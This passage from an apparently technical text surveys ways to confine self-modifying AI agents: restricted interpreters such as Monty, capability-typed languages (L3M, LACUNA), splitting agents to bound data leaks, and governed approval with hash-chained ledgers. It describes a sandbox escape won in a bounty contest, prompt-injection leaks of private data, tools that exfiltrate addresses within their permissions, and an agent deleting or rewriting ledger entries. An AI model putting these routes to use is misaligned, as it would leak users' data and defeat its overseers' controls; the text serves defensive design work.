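A step counter measures work well only if all steps take roughly the same amount of work. Setting a timeout is quick, but a command that sorts a million old messages could keep the host system busy for a long time and still count as one step. Developers of a small language can assign each command its own number of steps, for example one per message sorted, and subtract that number in the first rule instead of 1.

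The interpreter needs a limit on memory as well as on steps. In a language with text variables, forty lines of `note = note + note` take only forty steps, but each line doubles the text, so a single character grows to a terabyte.

A large language has too many operations to assign each one a step count by hand, so its interpreter may limit time instead. Monty, an interpreter for a subset of Python intended for code written by language models, does this. *monty 0.0.21*, the software company Pydantic's description of an early version, shows a 20-millisecond limit stopping an endless empty loop. Time limits are less predictable than step limits. A change that takes 0.9 seconds on a developer's copy may take 1.1 seconds on a busy server, where a one-second limit would abort it.

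Pydantic's *Resource limits* lists Monty's known gaps, including several in its time limits. Because checking the clock takes time, Monty's main loop does so only at every 256th instruction. A single instruction can start a long built-in operation, such as a sort, and overshoot the limit before the next check. The time limits also don't cover the initial translation of the program. Comparing some deeply nested values can take exponentially long without any check, and then only a deadline outside the interpreter can end the run.

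Monty estimates the size of many operations' results before running them and refuses those that would exceed the memory budget. A request to repeat one letter a trillion times therefore fails immediately. A sudden burst of smaller allocations can still exceed a hard limit, which kills the process running the program.

A program can't catch Monty's time and memory errors. Python programs can normally catch errors and continue, which would let a loop ignore the timeout. But Pydantic warns that execution is "not transactional", so after such an error the interpreter's internal data is unreliable and the host should discard the session. Anyone using Monty for change programs would therefore have to keep the draft configuration in the host system and commit it only after the program finishes normally.

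### Missing operations and forbidden ones

If the help-desk agent writes `delete_logs()`, the interpreter looks for the name in its table, finds nothing, and has no code to run. The call fails even though no rule forbids the agent to delete its logs. Likewise, Pydantic's *Security Model* states that Monty's programs cannot read a file, open a network connection or start another program unless a developer supplies host functions or folders, because "the capability does not exist in the bytecode VM", the part of Monty that executes instructions.

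An agent could instead write ordinary Python, with a filter that rejects programs that delete files. The running process would still contain the code for deleting files, so the filter would have to recognise every way a program can reach it. A large language has many, because a program can reach one function under several names or through other objects that refer to it. Filters for general-purpose languages have repeatedly missed some of them.

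Omissions from the table are also easier to notice than omissions from a list of forbidden functions. If a developer leaves out a useful command, the agent can't do something, and its rejected programs will soon show what is missing. With a list of forbidden functions, the developer may not notice that a dangerous one was left off until a program uses it.

In an outside review, Willison (2026) had an AI coding agent examine Monty's latest release. *pydantic-monty investigation* reports that unsupported features generally fail with structured errors, as intended, instead of reaching the host. This was one review by one tool, so it is better evidence about ordinary mistakes than about determined attacks.

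Monty supplies the time of day and randomness from the operating system by default. Neither can do much harm, but both make it harder to predict what a change will do. A program that reads the clock can behave one way on a developer's copy and another way in the live system. Pydantic lets developers remove both sources of variation by freezing the clock and fixing the starting point of the random numbers.

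The idea of containing a program by leaving operations out of its language is much older than language-model agents. In Tierra, an artificial-life system of the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for processor time and memory. The first of these programs was 80 instructions long and could only reproduce. The biologist Ray wrote in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that its descendants could not escape because they ran only on a virtual computer with its own machine language.

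Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, that a virtual computer "is a computer that could exist but doesn't". Real processors have different instructions, so an organism copied out of Tierra would be only data on one. Ray (1996) compared such an organism to a text file from a word processor and concluded that the arrangement provides "absolute security".

Ray's argument shows that an organism can't spread like a computer virus by copying its code to another machine. But "absolute" is too strong, because the virtual computer is itself a program on a real processor, with all the powers of an ordinary program. If it has a bug, an organism might make it do something its programmer didn't intend. Confinement was also easier in Tierra than it is for an agent's interpreter. Tierra's organisms competed for resources inside the virtual computer, whereas a change program has to alter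 something outside to be useful.

### Three ways to build one

Developers who write a small language from scratch also write its interpreter, and they can usually keep both short. The help desk's interpreter needs a parser for one line format, a table with five entries and a loop, and a reviewer can read all of it in an afternoon.

Designers can shape the language to suit whatever writes the programs. Ray wanted programs that could survive mutation, but virtually none of the possible programs in ordinary machine language work, so he designed a machine language for evolution. Becker and Gottschlich chose only eight instructions because fewer instructions leave fewer programs to search through. Even so, most of their initial random programs failed as soon as they ran.

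*AI Programmer*'s own interpreter could also simulate slow operations, such as writing to a disk, instead of performing them. Developers can do the same when they test a change program on a copy. For example, a simulated host function can record the agent's request for a training run without starting it.

The main attraction of using a subset of Python is that language models already write Python well. One way to enforce the subset is to put a filter in front of the standard Python interpreter, but this has the weakness described above. Monty's developers instead reused an existing Python parser and wrote a new interpreter that contains only the parts they want. Pydantic says that nothing in Monty lets a program call into native code. CaMeL, a 2025 research design that protects agents against malicious instructions hidden in their data, also has its own interpreter for a subset of Python.

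When a program in Monty calls a host function, the interpreter pauses and passes the host the function's name and arguments. For the first line of the help-desk program, these are `set_timeout` and 30. The host runs the real function and resumes the program with the result. While the program is paused, the host can save it to a file and resume it days later. The file includes the program's resource limits, and Monty doesn't verify that a saved program is genuine. If the agent could edit these files, it could alter a program after the admission check, so the files belong in the trusted base.

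A familiar language requires a large interpreter. Python has text, big numbers, classes, sorting and dozens of other features, each of which can contain a bug or bypass a limit. Setting a timeout requires none of them. A subset of Python therefore suits search routines and other tools better than changes to settings.

Running time is unlikely to be the deciding factor. Pydantic's *Monty* gives 0.80 milliseconds to obtain a fresh interpreter and run `1 + 1`, against 195 milliseconds for a local Docker container, a common kind of sandbox. Running ten commands in an existing sandbox took 0.40 milliseconds with Monty and 700 with Docker. These are Pydantic's own figures, and the test conditions favoured Monty. It used a pool of processes that were already running, while each container started from scratch. In the ten-command test, Monty also kept its state between commands, while the container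 setup reran all the earlier commands before each new one and so ran 55 in total.

Even 195 milliseconds doesn't matter for a help desk that changes its configuration once a week. The difference could matter for code that stays in the agent and runs many times on every message.

A third construction uses a compiler, which translates the whole program into machine code before it runs. Compiled programs are usually faster, but they run without an interpreter to count steps or look up names between instructions. The compiler has to build the restrictions into its output, for instance by adding a budget check to every loop iteration and producing calls only to permitted functions. Ray's comparison with a text file doesn't hold here, because the processor can run compiled code directly. A compiler that omits one check may therefore remove the restriction altogether.

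Mog, a small language for agents that write extensions to themselves, takes this route. Neward's software catalogue lists a working compiler, a 17-chapter guide, a compact reference for language models, and a capability system that governs access to the host. Mog's developers say that its security "has not been audited" and that it comes without guarantees. Mog shows that it is possible to build such a language, but it has not yet shown whether the restrictions hold against a hostile program.

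### Bugs in the interpreter

Unlike most restricted languages, Monty has faced public attacks. The company offered a bounty to anyone who could break out, and someone won the first round in under 48 hours by exploiting an error in how the interpreter managed memory. The error let a program reach something outside the language, even though the language had no operation for doing so.

A second round of the Hack Monty contest began at the end of May. Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports crashes and problems with resource limits, but no escape. That is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of security without knowing how many skilled people tried and for how long. Pydantic then opened a third round with a bounty of up to $20,000.

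Between rounds, Monty's developers moved the interpreter into a separate process, so that an interpreter crash no longer crashes the agent too. According to the package page for version 1.7.0 (Pydantic, 2026), no Monty process can ever be fully crash-proof against memory errors triggered by hostile input, though the page lists the release as stable. The developers evidently don't consider the language sufficient protection on its own.

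A small interpreter has fewer places for memory errors. The interpreter for the five commands could keep everything in fixed fields, so it wouldn't need to join text or grow lists. But even a small interpreter can contain errors. In the eight-instruction language, one instruction moves a pointer left along the row of bytes. If the interpreter doesn't check for the left end of the row, a program could write into the interpreter's own memory.

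### Host functions that do too much

Even a perfect interpreter gives a program all the power of its host functions. Suppose the help desk's developers replace five host functions with one, `set_config(key, value)`. The language now has fewer commands, but the agent can change every configuration field, including the logging switch and perhaps the lists of permitted arguments. Pydantic warns that host functions run with the full authority of the host process, and that a function which opens any file requested gives the program access to the whole file system.

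The company's documentation contains a small example of the problem, in which a program can call `withdraw` but not `close` on a bank account with a balance of 100. The list of permitted methods works as described, but `withdraw` subtracts whatever number it receives, so a request to withdraw −30 would raise the balance to 130. The example is only meant to illustrate the interface, and a real bank would check the amount. That check has to be in the host function because Python lets a program pass any number, whereas the help-desk language limits every argument to a fixed list.

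Host functions can also bypass protections elsewhere in the harness. Microsoft's *agent-framework-monty 1.0.0b261112* (2026), a package that connects Monty to the company's agent framework, warns that tool calls from inside generated code skip part of the agent's normal handling. As a result, the package doesn't support FIDES, one of the framework's security features. A developer who enforces the 50-euro refund limit in that handling would have to enforce it in the refund function as well.

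Finally, a host function might never return. The step counter can't interrupt it, because the interpreter executes no steps while it waits for the function to return. Monty's execution clock also stops during these waits, so a program could make one slow call after another without reaching its time limit. Monty therefore limits the number of calls to the host, by default to 1,000 per session. This limit doesn't help if a single call hangs, so every host function also needs its own deadline.

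## Limiting what a change may touch

Developers can also restrict a change language by limiting the effects its programs can have, while still allowing any computation, including loops and functions. Suppose the help-desk agent is writing itself a tool that counts last week's complaints by product. The tool needs loops, text and sorting, and the five commands offer none of these. It must also read mail, but it doesn't need to issue refunds or use the network. A language for this job would allow any computation, but reading mail would be the only effect it permits.

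### A program may do no more than its author

The limit usually follows one rule: a program that an agent writes gets at most the authority the agent already has. If auth(*x*) is the authority of *x*, then every program *p* that agent *a* writes must satisfy

auth(*p*) ⊆ auth(*a*).

An agent that can read mail and edit files in one folder may write a tool that does either or both, but not one that pays refunds. Developers then know the tool's limits without reading its code, because the agent could already do everything the tool can.

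*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for self-modifying agents that lets an agent change what it can request but not what it is allowed to affect. Installing a tool adds a name that the model can request, but every request must still meet all of these conditions: the process is alive and holds the right capability, the operation is within the limits of the task, a policy or a person allows it, the budget covers it, and it goes through a known host function. Authority can grow slightly, because a process that creates an object usually gets access to it, but this gives the process no power over anything that existed before.

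The help desk's `enable_tool(refund)` breaks the rule, which would reserve that command for someone who already has authority over refunds, such as a developer.

### Permission as an argument

If the host function that reads mail needs a capability token as an argument, a program without the token can't write a valid call. A *type system*, the part of a language that checks which kinds of value may go where, can verify this before the program runs. In simplified notation, the new tool might begin like this:

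```
count_complaints(mail: MailReader) -> Table
```

A reviewer can see from this line that the tool needs only a mail-reading token. If the body included code to pay a refund, the compiler would reject it because no refund token is available there.

Tokens limit what a program can do only if the program can't make them itself and can't reach any relevant effect without one. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls these conditions capability safety and capability completeness. Many languages fail them because of *reflection*, which lets a program find functions by name while it runs. Such a program might find the refund function without holding a token for it.

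### L3M, step by step

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that a group led from Amazon released as open source in September 2026. The harness and the extensions that agents write for it are both in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

Each agent has a *grant*, a record of what it may do. A human writes the first grant, and an agent can pass narrower grants to the agents it creates, called its children. When an agent starts, the harness makes a token for each permission in its grant. The file token lists the folders the agent may use, and the network token lists the hosts it may contact. L3M's host functions come in groups called *effect classes*, such as `FsReadEffects` for reading files and `NetEffects` for fetching web pages. The model's tool list includes only tools whose effects the agent's tokens cover, so forbidden tools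 are missing from it, just as `delete_logs()` is missing from the help desk's table.

The paper's main example is a tool that counts TODO comments, the notes programmers leave about unfinished work. Without such a tool, the agent has to open the files one after another, and the text of each passes through the model. Instead it can write a file called `todos.lean`. In simplified form, the file contains this:

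```
tool todos
    declares: FsReadEffects
    body:     for each file under src/:
                  count the TODO comments
              return the counts
```

Writing the file has no effect until the agent next starts, when the harness first checks that the file is a single Lean expression without certain constructs. It does this before the compiler fully processes the file, because processing Lean source can run code, and rejecting the program afterwards couldn't undo that code's effects. After processing, the harness checks what the program refers to and rejects unsafe code, code implemented outside Lean, and any attempt to construct a token.

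It also refuses definitions marked `partial`. Lean normally requires evidence that a recursive function terminates, and marking the function `partial` is the usual way to avoid that requirement. So these tools, which L3M calls sealed programs, probably lose some computational power too and come close to Turner's total language.

Next, the type check ensures that the program's body uses only the effects it declares, out of the eleven classes L3M offers to self-written tools. Finally, the harness compares the declared effects with the agent's tokens. The TODO counter declares only file reading, which every L3M agent may do within its own folders, so it appears in the model's tool list as `Program_todos`.

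When the model calls the program, the harness passes the agent's tokens to the program, and the host function for reading files checks each request against the token again. For instance, the function refuses to follow a symbolic link (a file that only points to another file) because the link could lead outside the permitted folder. The program's loop then runs as ordinary code, and the model reads one summary at the end.

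Small changes to the program run into different checks:

| Version of the tool | Result |
|---|---|
| reads files and declares it | the agent gets the tool |
| also fetches a web page, but declares only reading | the type check fails |
| declares both, but the agent has no network token | the types are correct, but the harness doesn't offer the tool |
| declares both, and the agent's token names one host | the agent gets the tool, but requests to other hosts fail |
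| constructs its own network token | the harness refuses the program |

A tool written by an agent can't call the model directly or run a shell. It can start a child agent, but the harness checks the child's grant against the grant of the agent that wrote the tool. Otherwise the tool could get around its limits by having a more powerful child do the work.

### What Lean proves and what it doesn't

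Some of L3M's checks come with proofs. One theorem establishes that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's at creation. Another establishes that a narrower grant never produces a token that a wider one would not. The two main theorems for self-written tools establish that accepted source contains none of the forbidden constructs and that every constant an accepted program names directly is permitted.

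The word "directly" limits the second theorem, which doesn't cover the code behind those constants or any other code it may call. The theorem also assumes that the compiler and the host functions are correct. No theorem shows that programs can't forge tokens, but a checking tool enforces this every time someone builds L3M. Eisenach and colleagues use design arguments and tests to support the claim that all the pieces together confine a malicious program, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved it. They also have no proof that malicious source can't affect the host system while the harness is loading it.

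The trusted base is also much bigger than the help desk's. It includes Lean's compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel, Git, and the service that runs the model.

In L3M, an agent's authority can exceed the stored grant of the first agent in its family tree, so that grant alone is not a valid bound. A child also gets access to its parent's own branches in Git, where L3M keeps its state, and the parent's stored grant doesn't list those branches. The developers have a Lean proof that the bound fails after one generation. The theorem they use instead adds each ancestor's own branches and mailboxes to the bound, and it no longer applies once a human hands out a new grant further down the tree. None of this looks dangerous, but an informal argument could easily have missed it.

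### The cost on Terminal-Bench

Eisenach and colleagues used Terminal-Bench to measure how much work an agent can still do under these limits. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a container and an instruction, then runs tests on the result. They chose 37 tasks that worked in their environment and that a public run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had finished in a median of an hour or less. All configurations used Claude Opus 5 with the same settings, a 75-minute deadline and three attempts per task.

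The most restricted agents had only *tame* tools, whose effects the harness can undo or whose reach is limited in advance by a token. They had no shell, because a shell runs arbitrary commands. In two other configurations the agent had a shell, but a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviewed each command. If the two models still disagreed at the end, the harness used a fixed answer, because no human was present.

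| Configuration | Tasks solved at least once in three attempts | Model calls per successful attempt | Tokens per successful attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all permission checks off | 59.5% | 53.0 | 4.43 million |
| L3M with shell, no review | 41.7% | 53.2 | 7.70 million |
| L3M with shell, reviewed, disputes approved | 40.5% | 100.9 | 12.10 million |
| L3M with shell, reviewed, disputes rejected | 43.2% | 107.3 | 12.81 million |
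| L3M, tame tools only | 27.0% | 53.3 | 7.74 million |
| L3M, tame tools only, no self-written tools | 24.3% | 41.5 | 6.17 million |

Eisenach and colleagues conclude that an agent with tame tools achieves about two thirds of what an agent with a shell does. This is right if we count tasks solved at least once. If we count successful attempts, the tame agent had 18 and the agent with a shell had 34, so the ratio is only about half, though Terminal-Bench is a hard test for an agent without a terminal.

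The result for self-written tools is disappointing. The increase from 24.3% to 27.0% of 37 tasks is a gain of one task, from nine to ten. Five of the 18 successful tame attempts used such tools, but they might have succeeded without them. The developers hadn't tuned the prompt to encourage tool writing, so a larger effect is possible, but this experiment doesn't show one.

Review didn't visibly change the success rate. The two reviewed configurations solved 15 and 16 of 37 tasks. The unreviewed shell's 41.7% doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 37, but it fits 15 out of 36, so one task may be missing from that row. Review required a lot of extra model work, though the reviewer eventually judged about 90% of shell commands safe. For about 6% of the reviewed commands, the agent ended up switching to a tame tool.

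Claude Code solved about 22 tasks with the same model. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap to their untuned harness, and the higher token use supports that explanation. But Claude Code's shell could reach the network and L3M's sandboxed shell can't, so the restrictions may account for some of the gap. Because the tasks weren't designed as attacks, the results are evidence of how the limits affect performance, but not of how well they hold.

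### LACUNA checks code where it will run

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Swiss university EPFL that applies types while the agent is running, without waiting for a restart. A program contains a call `agent[T](task)`, where `task` describes a job in plain language and `T` is the type of result the program needs. When execution reaches this call, the model writes Scala code. Before the code runs, the compiler checks it as though a developer had written it at that spot.

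The model's code may use any variable or function available there, including `agent`. It can therefore write loops and divide work among sub-agents, so it determines part of the agent's own control flow. In a long session it can improve a skill by defining a new function with the same name and type as the old one, and later calls will use the new version. Full Scala is Turing-complete and the types don't limit how deeply `agent` calls nest, so LACUNA lets developers set a maximum depth.

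In one example, a variable `balance` starts at 100. The task is to subtract 50 and return the new balance as a whole number. The model writes two lines:

```
balance -= 50
s"remaining: $balance"
```

The second line produces text where the program needs a number, so the compiler rejects both lines and `balance` stays at 100. The model gets the error message and can try again. An interpreter that ran the lines one by one would have subtracted the 50 before reaching the error.

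This protects only against errors the compiler can find. If both lines have the right types but a third contacts a server that is down, the subtraction has already happened when the third line fails. Developers who use LACUNA for changes to the host system would still want a draft configuration and a single commit.

LACUNA uses types of this kind to check the shape of a result, and it limits authority through *capture checking*, an experimental Scala feature that records in a function's type which capabilities the function uses. A developer can make a file capability available inside one block of the program. Model-written code in that block may read a file and return its text. The compiler rejects code that returns a function for reading files later, because that function would carry the capability out of the block. Without this check, a self-modifying agent could keep a temporary permission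 indefinitely by storing it inside a new tool.

Reflection and launching external programs both bypass these checks. Scala's "safe mode" forbids both, and Zhao and colleagues recommend running agents in it.

The developers tested the checker itself with roughly 400 cases. Each combines host code with a snippet that is either correct or contains a mistake agents commonly make, and the compiler handled all of them as intended. The cases don't involve a model, and the developers wrote them for their own system, so they are closer to an ordinary test suite than to an attack.

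On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions to be answered from a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, the best of three models answered 27.1% of 830 questions correctly. The compiler rejected 8.6% of that model's snippets, and two thirds of the questions needed no retry. Zhao and colleagues say that the checking doesn't reduce accuracy, but they didn't run the same agent without it for comparison.

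On τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations fairly close to those at a help desk, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks with DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash. The paper's results table gives 90.0% for the baseline agent, which uses the same model and ordinary tool calls. That difference of 14 points, or about 55 tasks, contradicts the abstract's claim that LACUNA is "on par with the baseline agent". The gap was largest in retail, where LACUNA solved 58.8% of tasks against the baseline's 80.9%, and the compiler rejected 22.4% of the generated code. With a weaker model, the compiler rejected 89% of the code for one of the telecom domains.

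Typed code may not be the cause, though. LACUNA builds on TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, who also had models write capability-checked Scala for τ²-bench. Across three models and two domains, these agents scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher than with ordinary tool calls, averaged over ten runs per task. At most 7.93% of the snippets needed a retry. LACUNA was tested with other models, with their reasoning switched off and only one run per task. Its more ambitious design may also be harder for a model to write code for.

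### When harmless permissions combine

Both systems enforce the containment rule, and an agent can obey it perfectly while leaking private data. Suppose the help-desk agent holds a token for customer records and a network token for the website that hosts the product manuals. It writes a tool to look up which product a customer owns and search for the manual. The tool could just as well contain this line:

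```
fetch("https://manuals.example/search?q=" + customer.address)
```

A tool may have permission to read a customer's address and to search an outside website. If it includes the address in a search, the address ends up in that site's server logs, even though the tool has no permissions beyond the agent's own. Limiting the network token to one host restricts who receives the data but doesn't stop it from leaving.

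Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a small formal model of the problem. A rule of the form {*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f* means that *f* becomes possible once *u*₁ and *u*₂ are both present. Let *u*₁ be reading private data, *u*₂ be using the network, and *f* be a leak. An agent with only *u*₁ and an agent with only *u*₂ can't reach *f* alone, but they can if they cooperate. Checking each agent separately therefore can't establish that the pair is safe. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied this kind of escalation for decades, so the proof mostly makes an old problem precise.

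An attacker can also cause an agent to leak data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining private data, outside communication and untrusted content, because language models tend to follow instructions in any text they read. One official GitHub tool combined all three, since it could read public issues written by an attacker, read private repositories, and publish their contents in a pull request. Untrusted content is hard to avoid at a help desk, which has to read mail from strangers.

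L3M allows a human to give one agent both access to private source code and unlimited network access. It also classifies a self-written tool that reads files and makes web requests as tame, because tokens limit both actions, so the tool runs without review.

The restriction has to apply to the agent as a whole. If developers only refused tools that declare both effects, the agent could write two tools, one that returns the customer's address to the model and one that fetches any page the model specifies. The model would then pass the address from the first to the second.

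### Splitting the agent in two

L3M gives the two permissions to different agents. In the example from Eisenach and colleagues, a *private agent* can read a project's source code but has no network access. A *researcher* can search a few indexes of scientific papers but has no access to the project. They communicate only by mail. The private agent asks for recent work on some method, and the researcher searches and mails back a summary.

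The private agent can still put secrets into its questions, but the amount of secret information that gets out has a limit. Let *S* be the source code, *M* everything the private agent mails, *E* everything the researcher sends to the outside world, and *Z* the public material. I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) is the *mutual information*: how much an outsider who already knows *Z* could learn about *S* from *E*, measured in bits. H(*M* | *Z*) is the *entropy* of the mail, which is roughly how much information it contains beyond what is public. If *M* always has a fixed length of *k* bytes, then

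I(*S*; *E* | *Z*) ≤ I(*S*; *M* | *Z*) ≤ H(*M* | *Z*) ≤ 8*k* bits.

The first step holds because the researcher knows about the source code only from the mail, and processing a message can't add information about where it came from. The second holds because the mail can't give more information than it contains, and the third because a byte has eight bits. The researcher can send gigabytes of queries without changing the limit.

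The bound needs strong assumptions. The mail must have a fixed length, for instance through padding, or the private agent could encode secrets in the length of its letters. The timing and number of letters can also carry information, as can any file or other resource that both agents can observe. All such routes must be closed or counted as part of *M*. L3M's grants separate the agents' permissions, but that separation doesn't rule out such routes, and L3M doesn't yet enforce a limit on *k*. The paper's appendix contains a design for an information budget, which nobody has implemented.

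The limit also protects short secrets such as passwords poorly, although it protects a large code base well. A single 200-byte question can carry 1,600 bits, enough for six 256-bit encryption keys. *M* covers the whole correspondence, so ten such questions a day for a hundred days come to 200,000 bytes.

Under the containment rule, an agent can't grant permissions it lacks, so a single agent that creates both the private agent and the researcher must have both permissions itself. That parent could leak everything on its own. The split is safest if a human sets up the two agents directly, or if the parent never reads untrusted text.

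Smaller messages put a tighter limit on how much private data can leak. In the unimplemented design, the researcher could send back a numbered list of options and the private agent could reply with just a number. A choice among 256 options reveals at most eight bits, however much private data the agent used to make it, provided the options contain nothing secret.

The same idea works in the opposite direction, against instructions hidden in untrusted text. The help desk could pass each incoming letter to a fresh agent with an empty grant and ask whether the customer wants a refund. A program would turn the reply into yes, no or unclear, and only that word would reach the main agent. An attacker who takes over the reading agent can choose only one of three words, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. A dishonest letter may well still produce a false "yes".

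### Keeping the permissions together

A split is awkward when an agent needs private data and the network for the same task. Odersky and colleagues let one agent have both but restrict what it can do with the data. Private text arrives inside a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can apply a function to the wrapped text only if the function is *pure*, meaning that it uses no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. In the help-desk example, the tool could extract the product name from a customer's record, but couldn't put the product name or the customer's address into a web request. The product name doesn't need this protection, so somebody with the right to unwrap data would have to release it before the tool could send it.

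Tests of the wrapper used a software project with secret files and ran 131 trials for each of two models. In some trials, files contained hidden malicious instructions, and in others the user asked for the secrets outright. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in any agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax M2.5 in eleven. The agents still completed 99.2% and 90.0% of their tasks with the wrapper on. The guarantee doesn't cover timing, so a program could still reveal a bit of information by running longer for some secrets than for others.

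LACUNA can use the same wrapper, but its main attack test only limited each agent to the capabilities its task required. The test came from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Seven of 949 attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one of 949 with o4-mini. Zhao and colleagues point out that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing a capability the task needs.

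Other designs make these decisions while the agent runs. *AgentCap* (2026) lets developers declare two permissions mutually exclusive, which is a simple way to prevent an agent from having access to both private data and the network. Zhang's runtime checks whether the agent may perform an operation, and it also labels data and checks those labels against the recipient before any data leaves. For the most sensitive data, a human can approve one particular transfer. The manual search would then need two permissions, one to contact the website and another to send it that customer's address.

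## Approving, recording and undoing a change

Limits on authority help only if every change meets them before it runs. Before it runs, a change program is just text, and the agent can write and discard drafts without affecting any customer. Most programming languages make it very easy to run text as code. Lisp has had a function for this, `eval`, since 1960, and a program can pass `eval` any code it has put together.

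McCann (2026), in *Governed Metaprogramming for Intelligent Systems*, argues that `eval` shouldn't be an ordinary function because it grants authority. A refund program that exists only as a description can't pay anyone until it runs. McCann therefore treats starting a program as an effect in its own right, which the agent has to request from the host system just as it would request a refund.

### Proposing a new version

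McCann built this idea into MashinTalk, a small language for AI workflows. A MashinTalk program can retrieve its own *form*, a tree of data that lists its steps, settings and the models it uses. It can then search the form, change a copy and compare the two. None of these operations has an effect outside the program, and the language has no `eval`. A form can become running code only through a request to make it the program's next version or a request to run it once as a temporary program. The host system checks the form in both cases.

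Let *f* be the form, σ the capabilities that the submitting program holds, and Π the policy in force. In slightly simplified notation, the approval rule is:

if Π ⊢ *f* : ok and CapSet(*f*) ⊆ σ, then materialize(*f*) = (Machine(*f*), approved).

"Materialize" is McCann's word for turning a form into a running program, and CapSet(*f*) is the set of capabilities that the form's steps require. The condition CapSet(*f*) ⊆ σ is the containment rule again, applied to the program's next version. The other condition, Π ⊢ *f* : ok, means that the form passes an inspection with four parts:

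```
CapSet(f)     ⊆  capabilities the policy allows
models(f)     ⊆  models the policy allows
structure(f)  follows the policy's rules, such as a maximum number of steps
cost(f)       ≤  budget
```

Each part of the inspection walks through a finite tree, so it always ends. The whole inspection takes less than 100 microseconds for a typical program. If the form fails for a reason *r*, the result is (⊥, rejected(*r*)), which means the host system starts nothing and records the reason.

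Neither of these rules covers a form that satisfies the policy but needs a capability that the submitting program lacks. Such a form doesn't qualify for approval, but it hasn't failed the inspection either. McCann says that every request leads to a decision, so the software presumably rejects such forms. The software's inspector also differs from the definition. It makes six checks, including one for the form's trust level, but the list of checks doesn't mention cost.

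### Swapping the model

McCann's main example is a program that classifies texts and can propose a stronger model for itself. In simplified notation:

```
introspect:  my_form = the program's own form
classify:    ask claude-sonnet-4-6 to classify the text
             and to report its confidence
propose:     if confidence < 0.7:
                 new_form = my_form, with claude-opus-4-6 in "classify"
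evolve:      submit new_form, with the confidence as evidence
```

Suppose the model returns a confidence of 0.62. While still running on Sonnet, the program changes one field in the copy of its form, from Sonnet to Opus, and submits the copy. The new version has the same steps and needs the same capabilities as the old one, so whether it passes inspection depends on whether Opus is on the list of allowed models and whether the higher cost fits the budget. If both hold, the new form becomes the program's next version. Otherwise, the program stays as it was.

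The evidence for this change is very weak because it is one model's opinion of its own answer to one text. The host system stores the evidence, but no approval condition refers to it, so the same form would also pass with a confidence of 0.99. The program also supplies the confidence figure itself, so developers who want to rely on such evidence should have the host system take it from its own logs.

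The help-desk agent can make a similar change with one line, `set_model(large)`, but a MashinTalk program submits a complete new version of itself, including everything that stays the same. If a developer edits the program while the proposal waits for approval, the approved version could overwrite that edit. A change program that sets only one field doesn't have this problem, unless the developer changed that field too.

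*HarnessX* lets developers set a risk threshold above which a human must approve an edit to the harness, although the published experiments never used this feature. For the help desk, `enable_tool(refund)` would be an obvious candidate for human approval, unlike `set_retries(2)`.

### The record

For every approved change, McCann's ledger stores the evidence, the difference between the old and new forms, and a *hash* of each. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data that changes if the data changes even slightly. A host system can use the old form's hash to check whether the program has changed since the agent wrote its proposal. The inspector also puts the form's hash in its report, which prevents an agent from getting approval for one form and then running another.

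A ledger is useful only if nobody can quietly edit it. McCann (2026), in *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance*, a companion paper, describes a chain of records in which each hash also depends on the one before:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

where *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry and H computes the hash. Anyone who alters entry 5 changes *h*₅, which then no longer matches the hash stored in the ledger. McCann proved that any modified entry breaks the chain, assuming that different inputs never produce the same hash.

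But by another of the theorems, the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. So an agent that could delete the ten newest entries would leave a ledger that still looks valid. An agent that could rewrite the whole ledger could also recompute all the hashes to match. Developers can detect both kinds of tampering by keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't write.

McCann used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that a MashinTalk program can't start a form without going through the check. The proof is about a mathematical model, so it applies to the real software only if the software behaves like the model and has no effects that the model leaves out. To test this, McCann compared the software with the model on random sequences of requests. The 188th input exposed a bug in the handling of capabilities that the ordinary tests had missed.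 McCann fixed it and reports no disagreement in more than 70,000 sequences. The bug was in the part of the software that has to get CapSet(*f*) ⊆ σ right, which is a good reason for random testing even when there are proofs.

### What the structure doesn't show

McCann concedes that a form can satisfy every rule and still behave badly, since Rice's theorem rules out a general check of behaviour. McCann writes, "Governance guarantees mediation, not policy soundness." But McCann overstates the case in calling structural inspection the strongest decidable analysis available, because a step-limited trial run on last week's mail also always ends and gives some evidence about behaviour.

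Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate of this kind in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. After a failure, an agent writes rules for itself in ordinary language. The gate, which the agent can't edit, replays up to three failed sessions and up to two sessions with parts that went well. It keeps a rule if a score for the original failure rises by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no other score falls by that much.

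The gate rejected 383 rules based on replays. Of these, 211 fixed the failure they were written for but damaged something that had worked before. A structural check would have passed them, because each was a paragraph of text in a permitted place. The gate probably missed other harmful rules, because each replay included only two protected sessions. When no replay was possible, the gate checked the next three sessions for the failure the rule was meant to fix, which can't reveal damage elsewhere.

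Changes that pass individually can also do harm together. In one of the test series, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna started 0.017 points ahead of the same agent without self-written rules. By the last quarter of the tasks it was 0.016 points behind, and its active rules had grown from 13 to 70, although each had passed the gate. *HarnessX* reports a similar failure, in which five edits of the same type went through without visible harm and the sixth caused a drop of 14%.

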